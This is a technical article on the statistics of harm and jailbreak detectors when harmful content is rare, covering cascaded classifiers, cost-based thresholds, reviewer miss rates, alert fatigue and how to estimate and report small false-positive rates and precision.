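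Errors within a conversation are seldom independent, because the messages share an author, a subject and a style. A nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist planning a murder may set off the detector repeatedly, while most people never do. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations are like this, and the detector flags 40% of their messages but only 0.2% of the messages in other conversations. The overall false-positive rate is still 1% per message, but the detector flags about 20% of harmless 100-message conversations, instead of the 63% it would flag if errors were independent.

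Both cases produce the same total number of false flags, an average of one per conversation. But in the second, about 80% of them fall on the nurses and novelists, who get around 40 each.

This matters when operators decide whether to act against an account, because they may treat repeated flags as stronger evidence. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and investigating them more carefully. Suppose an operator acts only after three messages in a conversation are flagged. If errors are independent, 8% of harmless 100-message conversations reach three flags. In the mixed case only about 2% do, but roughly 95% of those belong to people with a legitimate interest in the subject. Suspending these people automatically would be a mistake, and waiting for more flags would not correct it.

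Long replies, like long prompts, increase the chance of a false alarm if the detector stops the model at the first high score. Cunningham and colleagues trained their detector on scores averaged over 16 tokens and used a running average in deployment, so that a single token with an unusually high score would not block the reply.

### Adding a second stage

Operators can send flagged messages to a second detector before anyone acts on them. Suppose the second detector also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. In a million messages, it confirms 405 of the 450 true flags and about 100 of the 9,995 false ones:

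| | Recall | True flags | False flags | Precision | Review at two minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 90% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% | 348 hours |
| With an independent second stage | 81% | 405 | 100 | 80% | 17 hours |
| With a second stage that repeats 30% of the false alarms | 81% | 405 | 2,999 | 12% | 113 hours |

The last row is more realistic than the middle one because a hard harmless example may fool both detectors, especially if they learned from the same training data. Two independent flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100. But if the second detector repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, its flag multiplies the ratio by only 3 (90% ÷ 30%), for a combined ratio of 270.

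Recall drops because a harmful message now has to be flagged twice. An operator can recover most of the loss by lowering the first stage's threshold, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check. If the first stage caught 99% of harmful messages and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones, adding the same independent second stage would give a recall of 89% and a precision of 45%.

Cunningham and colleagues designed their system on this principle. Its first stage, a probe on Claude's internal activations, escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model. The system then used a weighted average of the two scores to decide which escalated queries to flag, and it flagged fewer than one in a hundred.

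A cascade also saves computing. In an earlier version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per query as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total.

The researchers found that the probe's scores correlated less with the language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is evidence that the two stages tend to miss different attacks. It does not show whether the stages share false alarms, which precision depends on. An operator can check this by running the second stage on a sample of the first stage's false alarms.

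### Setting the threshold from costs

If an operator can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the best threshold follows from Bayes' theorem. For a message with score s, let the likelihood ratio L(s) be how many times more common that score is among harmful messages than among harmless ones. L(s) differs from the detector's ratio of 90, which covers all scores above the threshold together.

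Flagging a message is a mistake only if it is harmless, and ignoring it is a mistake only if it is harmful. Flagging therefore has the lower expected cost when

P(harmful | s) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | s) × cost of a false alarm

The odds that the message is harmful are L(s) × π/(1 − π). Dividing both sides by P(harmless | s) and substituting these odds gives the rule to flag when

L(s) > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π

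Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. On an evenly split test set, the operator should flag any message whose likelihood ratio is above 0.001. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the ratio has to be above 2. A threshold that minimises the total harm from errors on the test set would therefore be far too low for real traffic.

Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set instead, and operators may choose one that fits the number of reviewers they have. Each choice implies a price for a miss, whether or not anyone has thought about it. The table shows this for the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.99, used on a million messages with 500 harmful ones:

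| How the operator sets the threshold | Recall | False flags | Precision | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on an evenly split test | 95% | 53,200 | 0.9% | 2,200 |
| Assumed cost ratio of 1,000 | 92% | 31,700 | 1.4% | 1,000 |
| Assumed cost ratio of 100 | 77% | 5,300 | 6.8% | 100 |
| Budget of 1,000 flags | 54% | 730 | 27% | 13 |
| Best F1 at the real prevalence | 39% | 175 | 53% | 3.5 |

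The threshold with the best F1 on the balanced test leads to about 1,800 hours of review per million messages. An operator might accept that for suicidal messages but would be unlikely to for mild insults, and F1 doesn't account for the difference. Recalculating F1 for the real prevalence cuts the workload to about 12 hours, but only by treating a missed message as no worse than three or four false alarms, whatever the harm.

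Reviewing 1,000 flags takes 33 hours, and an operator with few staff may have no alternative to a fixed budget of that size. But a fixed budget adapts poorly to changes in prevalence. If harmful messages became ten times as common, the cost-based rule would lower the threshold, because each flag would be more likely to be right. The budget would instead force the operator to raise the threshold slightly, and reviewers could find at most 1,000 of the 5,000 harmful messages.

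Developers can also limit the false-positive rate and then catch as much harmful content as possible within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on refusals. The system could refuse at most 5% of single-turn queries from WildChat. Compared with the unguarded model, its refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

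This method doesn't require an estimate of prevalence or of how much harm a miss does, so it is practical for rare catastrophic harms. But the limits are set on test collections, and the rate in production traffic can differ. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

The costs in the rule are hard to estimate. The cost of a miss should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented, so if reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of the harmful messages they see, that cost falls by a third and the threshold should be higher. The costs also depend on the action a flag triggers, so an operator can use several thresholds on the same score, with a low one for showing a banner and a much higher one for automatic refusal.

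### How people search for rare targets

Reviewers are often the last stage of a detection system, and they tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people in the original laboratory experiment missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the share was 50%.

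| | In the clinic, about 1% cancer | In the laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one found each of the other eight. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since people should try harder when the patients seem real.

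Most experiments suggest that rarity changes a searcher's threshold for reporting a target but not their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and the average shift was very large (1.8 standard deviations). Sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

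The searchers moved to a stricter point on much the same ROC curve. Under the cost-based rule, the threshold should also rise when prevalence falls, so this move isn't necessarily an error. It is an error if a miss is so harmful that the threshold should have stayed low.

Lapses of attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to such lapses.

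A moderator sees only flagged messages, so the prevalence the moderator faces is the detector's precision. For the example detector that is 4.3%, which is within the 2% to 5% range used in most low-prevalence experiments. If moderators missed 30% of the harmful messages in their queue, as the radiologists did in the clinic, the system's overall recall would be 63% instead of 90%. A second stage that raised precision to 80% would probably reduce both the share of harmful messages that moderators miss and their workload.

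These results may not apply well to moderation, since most of the experiments involved searching images for a letter, a weapon or a tumour. The effect can even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted borderline cases into categories without feedback. As examples of a category became rarer, people began to include milder ones. A moderator judging ambiguous messages without feedback might therefore confirm too many flags. In visual search, feedback after every trial made people stricter about rare targets, perhaps because they kept learning that there was usually nothing to find.

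#### Attempts to reduce the misses

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in one series of experiments, the second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. A second detector can likewise share the first one's errors.

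Showing people more targets works better. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a weapon. Between these images, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 in which half the images contained a weapon and people were told whether they had been right. Misses fell to the rate seen when targets are common, but false alarms rose.

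Becker and colleagues obtained a better result with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls at 10% prevalence. Adding 50 trials with feedback raised the share of targets found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The benefit did not clearly depend on whether the extra trials came in one block or were scattered through the task. In a second experiment, with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A platform that planted known harmful messages in its review queue might therefore mainly improve detection of harms that resemble the planted ones. It would also learn how many of the planted messages its moderators miss. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into luggage scans.

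Planted cases take time that reviewers could spend on real ones. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved went to planted targets, which raised the apparent prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting targets increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. They advised against a clinical trial, though each experiment had only seven pairs of initial searchers.

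### Alert fatigue

People who receive many unhelpful alerts may also start to ignore them. This has long been a problem in hospitals, where software warns doctors about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors in one emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 medication alerts. Overriding is often the right decision, so this figure alone doesn't show how many useful alerts the doctors ignored.

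In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

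The number of patients or visits made no difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers also tracked acceptance of six new reminders to see whether clinicians gradually got used to them, and found no steady decline. In an earlier study they cite, responses to a clinical trial recruitment alert did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The study is observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also had no record of which alerts were useful, so they used repetition as a rough sign that an alert was uninformative. They still suggest that reducing repeats is a promising way to limit fatigue, and cite earlier work in which clinicians overrode alerts less often after a hospital system dropped irrelevant ones.

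Harm detectors' false flags cluster too, so one conversation can produce many of them. If a novelist's conversation sets off the detector 40 times, an operator can show the reviewer one case with 40 marked passages. The reviewer then makes one decision instead of 40, and the detector's threshold and recall stay the same.

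## Measuring a very small false-positive rate

At a prevalence of 0.05%, a detector with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.045% for half its flags to be right. A small test can't show whether it meets that standard. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce no false positives on 1,000 harmless messages 61% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 37% of the time.

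The two rates differ by only a twentieth of a percentage point, but when harm is rare, doubling the false-positive rate roughly halves precision:

| Prevalence | Precision at a false-positive rate of 0.05% | Precision at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 47.4% | 31.0% |
| 0.005% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.0005% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

At 0.05% prevalence, precision drops by only about a third, because a large share of flags are still correct. The same absolute error in recall, such as 89.95% instead of 90%, would make almost no difference.

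### When a test finds no false alarms

Suppose a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless messages. Its measured false-positive rate is zero, so Bayes' formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence. But a detector with a true false-positive rate of f has a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ of passing n independent harmless messages without an error. Setting this probability to 5% gives the rule of three, f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, in samples of more than 30.

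If a detector flags none of 1,000 benign test messages, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.3%. At 0.05% prevalence and 90% recall, that false-positive rate would give a precision of 13%, so the test result is compatible with any precision from 13% to 100%.

A confidence interval for the test precision wouldn't reveal this. If the detector flagged 900 test examples and all the flags were right, the 95% interval would run from about 99.6% to 100%. That interval is correct for an evenly split test set, where a false-positive rate of 0.3% would lower precision only to 99.7%.

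Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, describes a more extreme case, in which a medical test gives a single positive result and that result is correct. The test's estimated precision is 100%, and the simplest textbook method gives that estimate an interval of zero width. A better method gives an interval from 3% to 100%, however many people took the test. Flater also describes a spam filter that let a spam message through because it contained several words that had appeared in three or fewer training emails, all legitimate. The filter treated these words as its strongest evidence.

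The rule of three gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The actual rate is probably lower, so an operator who hired reviewers for a rate of 0.3% would probably hire too many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test result with a prior distribution of plausible rates. When there are no errors to count, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 1,000 harmless messages with no false positives, a uniform prior gives an expected false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.05%. The corresponding precisions are 31% and 47%. The paper therefore favours priors based on real information, which for a detector could be the false alarms of its previous version.

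*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several cautious limits makes an estimate more pessimistic. A developer who calculates precision from the upper limit for false positives and the lower limit for recall, as Tuzhykov did, assumes the worst plausible value for both at once. This is reasonable for a claim that a detector is good enough to deploy, but less so for a staffing plan.

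### Intervals for small rates

Most introductory textbooks give the 95% interval as p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of items. This interval works badly for rare errors. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. About 15% of samples of that size contain exactly one error, and adding one item moves the upper end of the interval for those samples from just above the true rate to just below it.

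The Wilson interval contains the true rates that would not make the observed result too surprising. For x false alarms among n harmless items, it is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√n/(n + z²) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If x is zero, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which is 0.38% for 1,000 items. This is higher than the 0.3% from the rule of three mainly because the Wilson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. At a rate of 0.38%, precision would be 10.5%.

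The Wilson interval is also less reliable near zero. Brown and colleagues show that if the true rate is so low that the test should produce only about 0.18 false alarms on average, the interval contains the true rate about 84% of the time, because a single false alarm puts the whole interval above it. For a harm detector, this error is at least cautious, since it overestimates the false-positive rate. The older Clopper–Pearson interval always contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but Brown and colleagues consider it wastefully wide for most purposes.

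Even a test with several false alarms can leave precision very uncertain. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector of malicious instructions that wrongly flagged nine of 342 safe records, or 2.6% (Wilson interval 1.4% to 4.9%). It caught 99.4% of 311 malicious records (interval 97.7% to 99.8%). If 0.05% of real records were malicious, the uncertainty about the false-positive rate alone would put precision between 1.0% and 3.4%. The uncertainty about recall would change precision by only about 2% in relative terms, even though the two groups of records were similar in size.

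### How many harmless items a test needs

Reversing the rule of three gives n = 3/f, where n is the number of harmless messages a detector must classify without a false positive to support a false-positive rate below f. In the example, a precision of at least 50% requires a rate below 0.045%, so the detector must classify about 6,700 harmless messages without a false positive. A precision of 90% requires a rate of about 0.005%, which raises the number to 60,000.

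A good detector can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true rate is 0.01%, well below the limit, it still has about an even chance of at least one false alarm in 6,700 messages. Larger tests can allow a few false alarms and support the same claim:

| False alarms allowed | Harmless messages needed, approximately | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|
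| 0 | 6,700 | 51% |
| 1 | 10,500 | 72% |
| 2 | 14,000 | 83% |
| 5 | 23,400 | 97% |

The developers have to choose the row before the test. If they start with 6,700 messages and add more whenever the result disappoints them, a bad detector has several chances to pass, and the confidence level is no longer 95%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar mathematics to tests of whether AI models produce harmful outputs. Kaur asks how far a result with no errors should shift the odds between two possible rates. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, each clean item multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.999/0.9995. After 520 clean items the combined factor is 0.77, which hardly distinguishes the two rates. One error among the 520 would make the factor 1.54. The same calculation holds for false alarms. Cutting the odds to a tenth would take about 4,600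 clean items.

Estimating the rate accurately takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. With k false alarms, the relative margin of error is about 1.96/√k, or 62% for ten false alarms and 20% for a hundred. In an example from Brabec and colleagues, a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 10,000 harmless cases produces only ten false alarms. The Wilson interval is then 0.05% to 0.18%, so at 0.05% prevalence and 90% recall, precision could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. To measure a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value, developers need nearly 100 false alarms, which takes about 190,000 harmless messages. Live traffic is an easy source of this many messages, since the flag rate puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate without any labels.

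An even split between harmful and harmless messages is therefore a poor use of a large labelling budget. If every label costs the same, the relative error of the likelihood ratio is smallest when the number of harmless messages per harmful one is

√((1 − FPR)/FPR × TPR/(1 − TPR))

For a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the best test set has about 134 harmless messages for each harmful one. With 200,000 labels, it would have about 1,500 harmful messages. It would still be enriched, because its harmful share of 0.74% is about 15 times the prevalence in deployment.

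### A bound on the error in precision

Brabec and colleagues worked out how errors in the two measured rates combine. Precision depends on the two rates only through their ratio, so its lowest plausible value combines the top of the interval for the false-positive rate with the bottom of the interval for recall, and its highest value does the reverse. Let e_F be half the width of the first interval divided by the measured false-positive rate, and let e_T be the same for recall. The gap between the highest and lowest precision is greatest at one particular prevalence, where it equals

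Δ = (1 − √ρ) / (1 + √ρ), with ρ = (1 − e_F)/(1 + e_F) × (1 − e_T)/(1 + e_T)

Δ equals the larger of the two relative errors when they are the same and is smaller than it otherwise, so the larger relative error is an upper bound on the uncertainty of precision at any prevalence.

In their example, recall is 60% plus or minus 6 percentage points, and the false-positive rate is 0.1% plus or minus 0.01 points. Both relative errors are 0.1, so the range of possible precision is never wider than 10 points. If the margin on the false-positive rate grows to 0.05 points, its relative error is 0.5 and the bound rises to 50 points. The range is actually widest, at about 31 points, when prevalence is about 0.145%. Precision could then be anywhere from 34% to 66%, which leaves open whether most flags are right or wrong.

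The bound has two drawbacks for very rare harm. It requires each margin to be smaller than the measured rate, so it doesn't cover a test with no false alarms. It also expresses uncertainty in percentage points, so a large relative uncertainty can look small when precision is low. With the wider margin and a prevalence of 0.001%, precision would lie between 0.36% and 1.3%. That range is less than one point wide, but the low end means more than three times as many false flags per true flag as the high end.

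### Discarding data to match the real prevalence

Some researchers discard items from a test set to make its share of harmful items realistic. Brabec and colleagues argue against this and demonstrate the drawback with photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They used an image classifier to detect agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of the photographs. They estimated the precision-recall curve for a prevalence of 1% in two ways. First, they kept every photograph and recalculated precision with Bayes' formula. Then they randomly discarded photographs of other things until agamas made up 1% of the remaining 5,000, and repeated this 30 times.

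The 30 curves differed considerably from one another and from the curve based on all the data. Each smaller set kept the same 50 or so agamas but only about a tenth of the other photographs, and so about a tenth of the false alarms. This roughly triples the relative error of the false-positive rate. The experiment covers only one classifier and one kind of animal. The full curve also has sampling error because there were so few agamas, but the smaller sets share that error, and discarding photographs adds to it.

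Matching the real prevalence in a typical enriched test set would mean discarding harmful messages, which is even worse. With 1,000 harmless messages and a prevalence of 0.05%, the matching number of harmful messages is about 0.5, so the developers could not keep even one.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that in research on malicious Android apps, the share of malware in a test set must be as close as possible to its share in the wild, which the paper puts at about 10%. One detector, trained on data with 90% malware, had an F1 score of 0.96 when malware also made up 90% of the test set, but 0.30 when it made up 10%.

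They are right that people take published scores at face value, and a test set with the real ratio of harmful to harmless apps gives precision and F1 scores that need no conversion. But their experiment also supports recalculating the scores. When they randomly removed harmless apps from the test set, recall stayed the same and precision rose, as Bayes' formula predicts, so they could have calculated the scores for any ratio without removing anything.

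Their rule is also much easier to follow when 10% of cases are malicious. Their dataset had 129,728 apps, including 12,735 malicious ones, so they had plenty of data for estimating both error rates. Even so, they avoided more drastic subsampling because it would have made the results less statistically reliable. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) made the same concession in an extended study of 259,230 apps, also titled *TESSERACT*. They kept the 10% share but warned against treating it as a universal benchmark, because estimates vary and the real share changes. A developer who recalculates precision can simply enter a new prevalence.

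A random sample of traffic contains the right mix of harmless items, which no formula can supply. It also draws harmful and harmless items from the same period. Pendlebury and colleagues require this because a detector might otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones. Developers don't get these benefits by discarding items from an artificial test set until its ratio of harmful to harmless items matches real traffic. They can get most of these benefits by drawing a large random sample to measure the false-positive rate and collecting extra harmful items separately to measure recall.

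### Harmful items in the harmless pool

A large harmless pool is likely to contain some harmful items, because nobody can read 190,000 messages without mistakes. If a share ε of the pool is really harmful, the detector's apparent false-positive rate is

(1 − ε)·FPR + ε·TPR

Suppose 0.1% of the messages in a pool assumed to be benign are actually harmful, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a true false-positive rate of 0.05%. Its apparent false-positive rate is 0.14%, because the harmful messages it correctly flags add 0.09%. Nearly two thirds of its supposed false alarms are therefore correct. At 0.05% prevalence, the developers would calculate a precision of 24% when the real figure is 47%. A perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while a detector that missed all the harmful messages in the pool would have no correct detections counted as false positives.

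Labeling mistakes in the harmful half of the test set matter much less. If 1% of the supposedly harmful messages are harmless, measured recall drops from 90% to only about 89%.

The contamination can be much worse when developers assume that everything an existing system did not flag is harmless. In the random Bluesky sample described earlier, at least 2.1% of the posts the platform had not flagged were unsafe. On such a pool, a new detector with 90% recall would have an apparent false-positive rate of at least 1.9% even if it never flagged a harmless post.

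Dropping doubtful items from a test set can make the false-positive rate look too low. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged it, and as malware if at least four had. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the source collection, because including them could have disadvantaged detectors designed around a different cutoff. This makes the labels more reliable, but a deployed detector has to judge the doubtful apps as well. If it wrongly flags the harmless ones among them more often than it flags other harmless apps, the test understates its false-positive rate. Labels can also change over time. The researchers ended their sample in December 2016, partly because earlier work had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

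#### Rechecking what the detector flags

Developers can remove most of the contamination by rereading the messages that the detector flags. In a pool of 100,000 messages with 100 hidden harmful ones, the example detector flags about 140, of which 90 are harmful. Rereading all 140 takes a few hours at most. Correcting the labels on the 90 harmful ones brings the measured false-positive rate back to about 0.05%. The ten harmful messages that the detector missed stay in the pool, but they barely affect the rate.

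The same recheck can inflate recall, because a test set built from a detector's own flags leaves out the harmful messages it missed. If the developers added the 90 corrected messages to a set of 100 harmful messages, of which the detector had caught 90, measured recall would rise from 90% to about 95%. The developers should remove the corrected messages from the harmless pool but not add them to the set that measures recall.

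Rechecking only one detector's flags can also make comparisons between detectors unfair. Suppose detectors A and B each catch half of the 100 hidden harmful messages, independently of each other, and both have a true false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the developers recheck only A's flags, 25 of B's correct flags still count as errors, and B's apparent rate is 0.075%, 50% higher than A's. Rechecking every item that either detector flagged solves this problem.

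Reviewers who know that a detector flagged a message may agree with it too readily. If they wrongly labeled ten of the 50 false alarms as harmful, the measured false-positive rate would fall to 0.04%. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing flagged and unflagged messages and hiding which are which. The unflagged messages also provide a little evidence about misses. If reviewers read 1,000 random unflagged messages and found none harmful, up to 0.3% of the unflagged messages could still be harmful. That would be about 300 in this pool, compared with the 90 that the detector caught.

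### Messages from the same user

All these sample sizes assume that errors on different items are independent, and Kaur attaches the same condition to the results for AI models. Errors on messages from the same user or conversation are often not independent. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 1% of messages overall, but 40% of those from nurses and novelists, who had 2% of the harmless conversations, and 0.2% of the rest.

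Suppose the developers test this detector on 1,000 harmless messages, 100 from each of ten conversations. There is an 82% chance that none of the conversations belongs to a nurse or novelist, in which case the measured false-positive rate would be about 0.2%. If exactly one does, the measured rate would be about 4%. The test would almost never give a figure near the true 1%, but it usually would if the developers took one message from each of 1,000 conversations instead.

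Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. For groups of m items each, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)·c)

where c is the correlation between errors on two items from the same group. In this example c is about 0.31, so the 1,000 messages provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. An interval that treats them as 1,000 separate trials would be far too narrow.

The easiest remedy is to take one message per user. If developers want to keep more, they can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of single messages. Similarly, if a newsletter appears 500 times in the harmless pool, the copies amount to only one test of the detector. Deleting the copies isn't always right, though, because a newsletter that reaches thousands of people in real traffic can produce thousands of false flags. The developers should keep its weight when they calculate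 the false-positive rate, but count it as a single item when they calculate the confidence interval.

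## Converting test results to deployment prevalence and reporting them

Developers can use the results of an enriched test to estimate precision in real traffic. They need to know how many harmful and harmless items they tested, and how many of each the detector flagged.

1. Calculate recall from the harmful items and the false-positive rate from the harmless ones.
2. Choose a range of plausible prevalences for the stream, with the same unit and the same definition of harm as the test.
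3. Apply Bayes' formula at each prevalence.
4. Carry the uncertainty of the two error rates through the formula, so that each precision has an interval.

For the example detector, the first step gives a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for suicidal messages is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, so a sensible range for prevalence might be 0.01% to 0.2%.

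Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, give a convenient interval for the fourth step. It uses the log odds of precision, which keeps both ends between 0 and 100%. With n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless test items, the variance of the log odds is

(1 − TPR)/(TPR·n₁) + (1 − FPR)/(FPR·n₀)

For the example detector this is about 0.099. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying the odds by 1.85:

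| Prevalence | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 0.05% | 4.3% | 2.4% to 7.7% |
| 0.2% | 15.3% | 8.9% to 25.1% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 32.9% to 62.8% |

Recall contributes only about 0.1% of the variance, so testing more harmful messages would hardly narrow these intervals. The formula treats the prevalence as known, and it fails if the test produced no false positives. In that case, developers need an upper limit for the false-positive rate instead. If several messages come from the same user, developers can resample whole users, as described earlier, and convert the error rates from each resample.

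Ying and colleagues give an example of how to choose prevalences. In their sample of 100 premature infants, 29 had an eye disease serious enough for referral. People reading photographs of the infants' eyes flagged 28 of these 29 and 10 of the other 71, so precision in this enriched sample was 74%. In the full study of 1,257 infants, 19.4% had the disease, but the share ranged from 8.8% to 29.7% across hospital units. The researchers therefore calculated precision at prevalences from 5% to 30% and found that it rose from 26.5% to 74.6%.

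### Plotting precision against prevalence

Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic axis so that readers can tell 0.01% from 0.1%. The curve is S-shaped and crosses 50% precision at a prevalence of 1/(1 + likelihood ratio), which is 1.1% for the example detector. A detector with ten times the likelihood ratio has almost the same curve, shifted left by a factor of ten, and reaches 50% precision at a prevalence of about 0.11%.

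The uncertainty appears as a band around the curve. For the example detector, the edges of the band cross 50% precision at prevalences of 0.6% and 2.0%. An operator who knows only that fewer than one message in 1,000 is harmful can therefore see that most flags will be wrong. Marking the test prevalence on the plot also helps, because readers can then see that the test result is on the flat top of the curve while the expected traffic is near the bottom.

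Each curve describes a single threshold, so a detector used at three thresholds needs three curves. Differences at very low precision are easier to see on a logarithmic vertical axis than on a linear one.

### When a paper gives only precision

The odds conversion used earlier for points on a PR curve also works for a single published precision, as long as the paper gives the test prevalence p:

odds of precision in deployment = odds of precision on the test × (π/(1 − π)) / (p/(1 − p))

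Rounding limits how accurately deployment precision can be calculated from a reported test precision. A reported precision of "0.99" could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to odds of 66 to 199. If the test set was evenly split, dividing those odds by 1,999 puts precision between 3% and 9% at 0.05% prevalence. Reporting one more digit, as in "98.9%", narrows that range to between 4.1% and 4.5%. These ranges don't include sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

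A reported precision of 1.00 can't be converted to deployment precision. It might be 0.995 rounded up, which would mean 9% precision in traffic, or the test might have produced no false positives at all.

The conversion also requires p, the share of test items that are harmful. At a deployment prevalence of 0.05%, a test precision of 99% would become about 0.5% if 90% of the test items were harmful and 31% if 10% were.

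Some papers give F1 and recall but leave out precision. The reader can recover it first:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

Rounding also makes deployment precision uncertain here. With a recall of exactly 0.90 on an evenly split test set, an F1 rounded to 0.94 is consistent with a precision anywhere from 1.8% to 8.6% in traffic.

### Weighting the test items

Developers who still have the individual test results can weight them instead. Each harmful item gets a weight of π/p and each harmless item gets (1 − π)/(1 − p). On the evenly split test, with a deployment prevalence of 0.05%, the weights are 0.001 and 1.999. The example detector's 900 true flags then count as 0.9 and its 10 false flags as 19.99, so precision is 0.9 ÷ 20.89, or 4.3%.

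This matches Bayes' formula, and the ratio of the two weights is the w of 1,999 used earlier for fixed-ratio precision. The full weights also keep the total at 2,000 items, so the weighted flag rate is 20.89 ÷ 2,000, or 1.04%, which is the rate the operator should expect in traffic. Many software libraries accept item weights, so developers can calculate F1 or a precision-recall curve for the new prevalence with their existing code.

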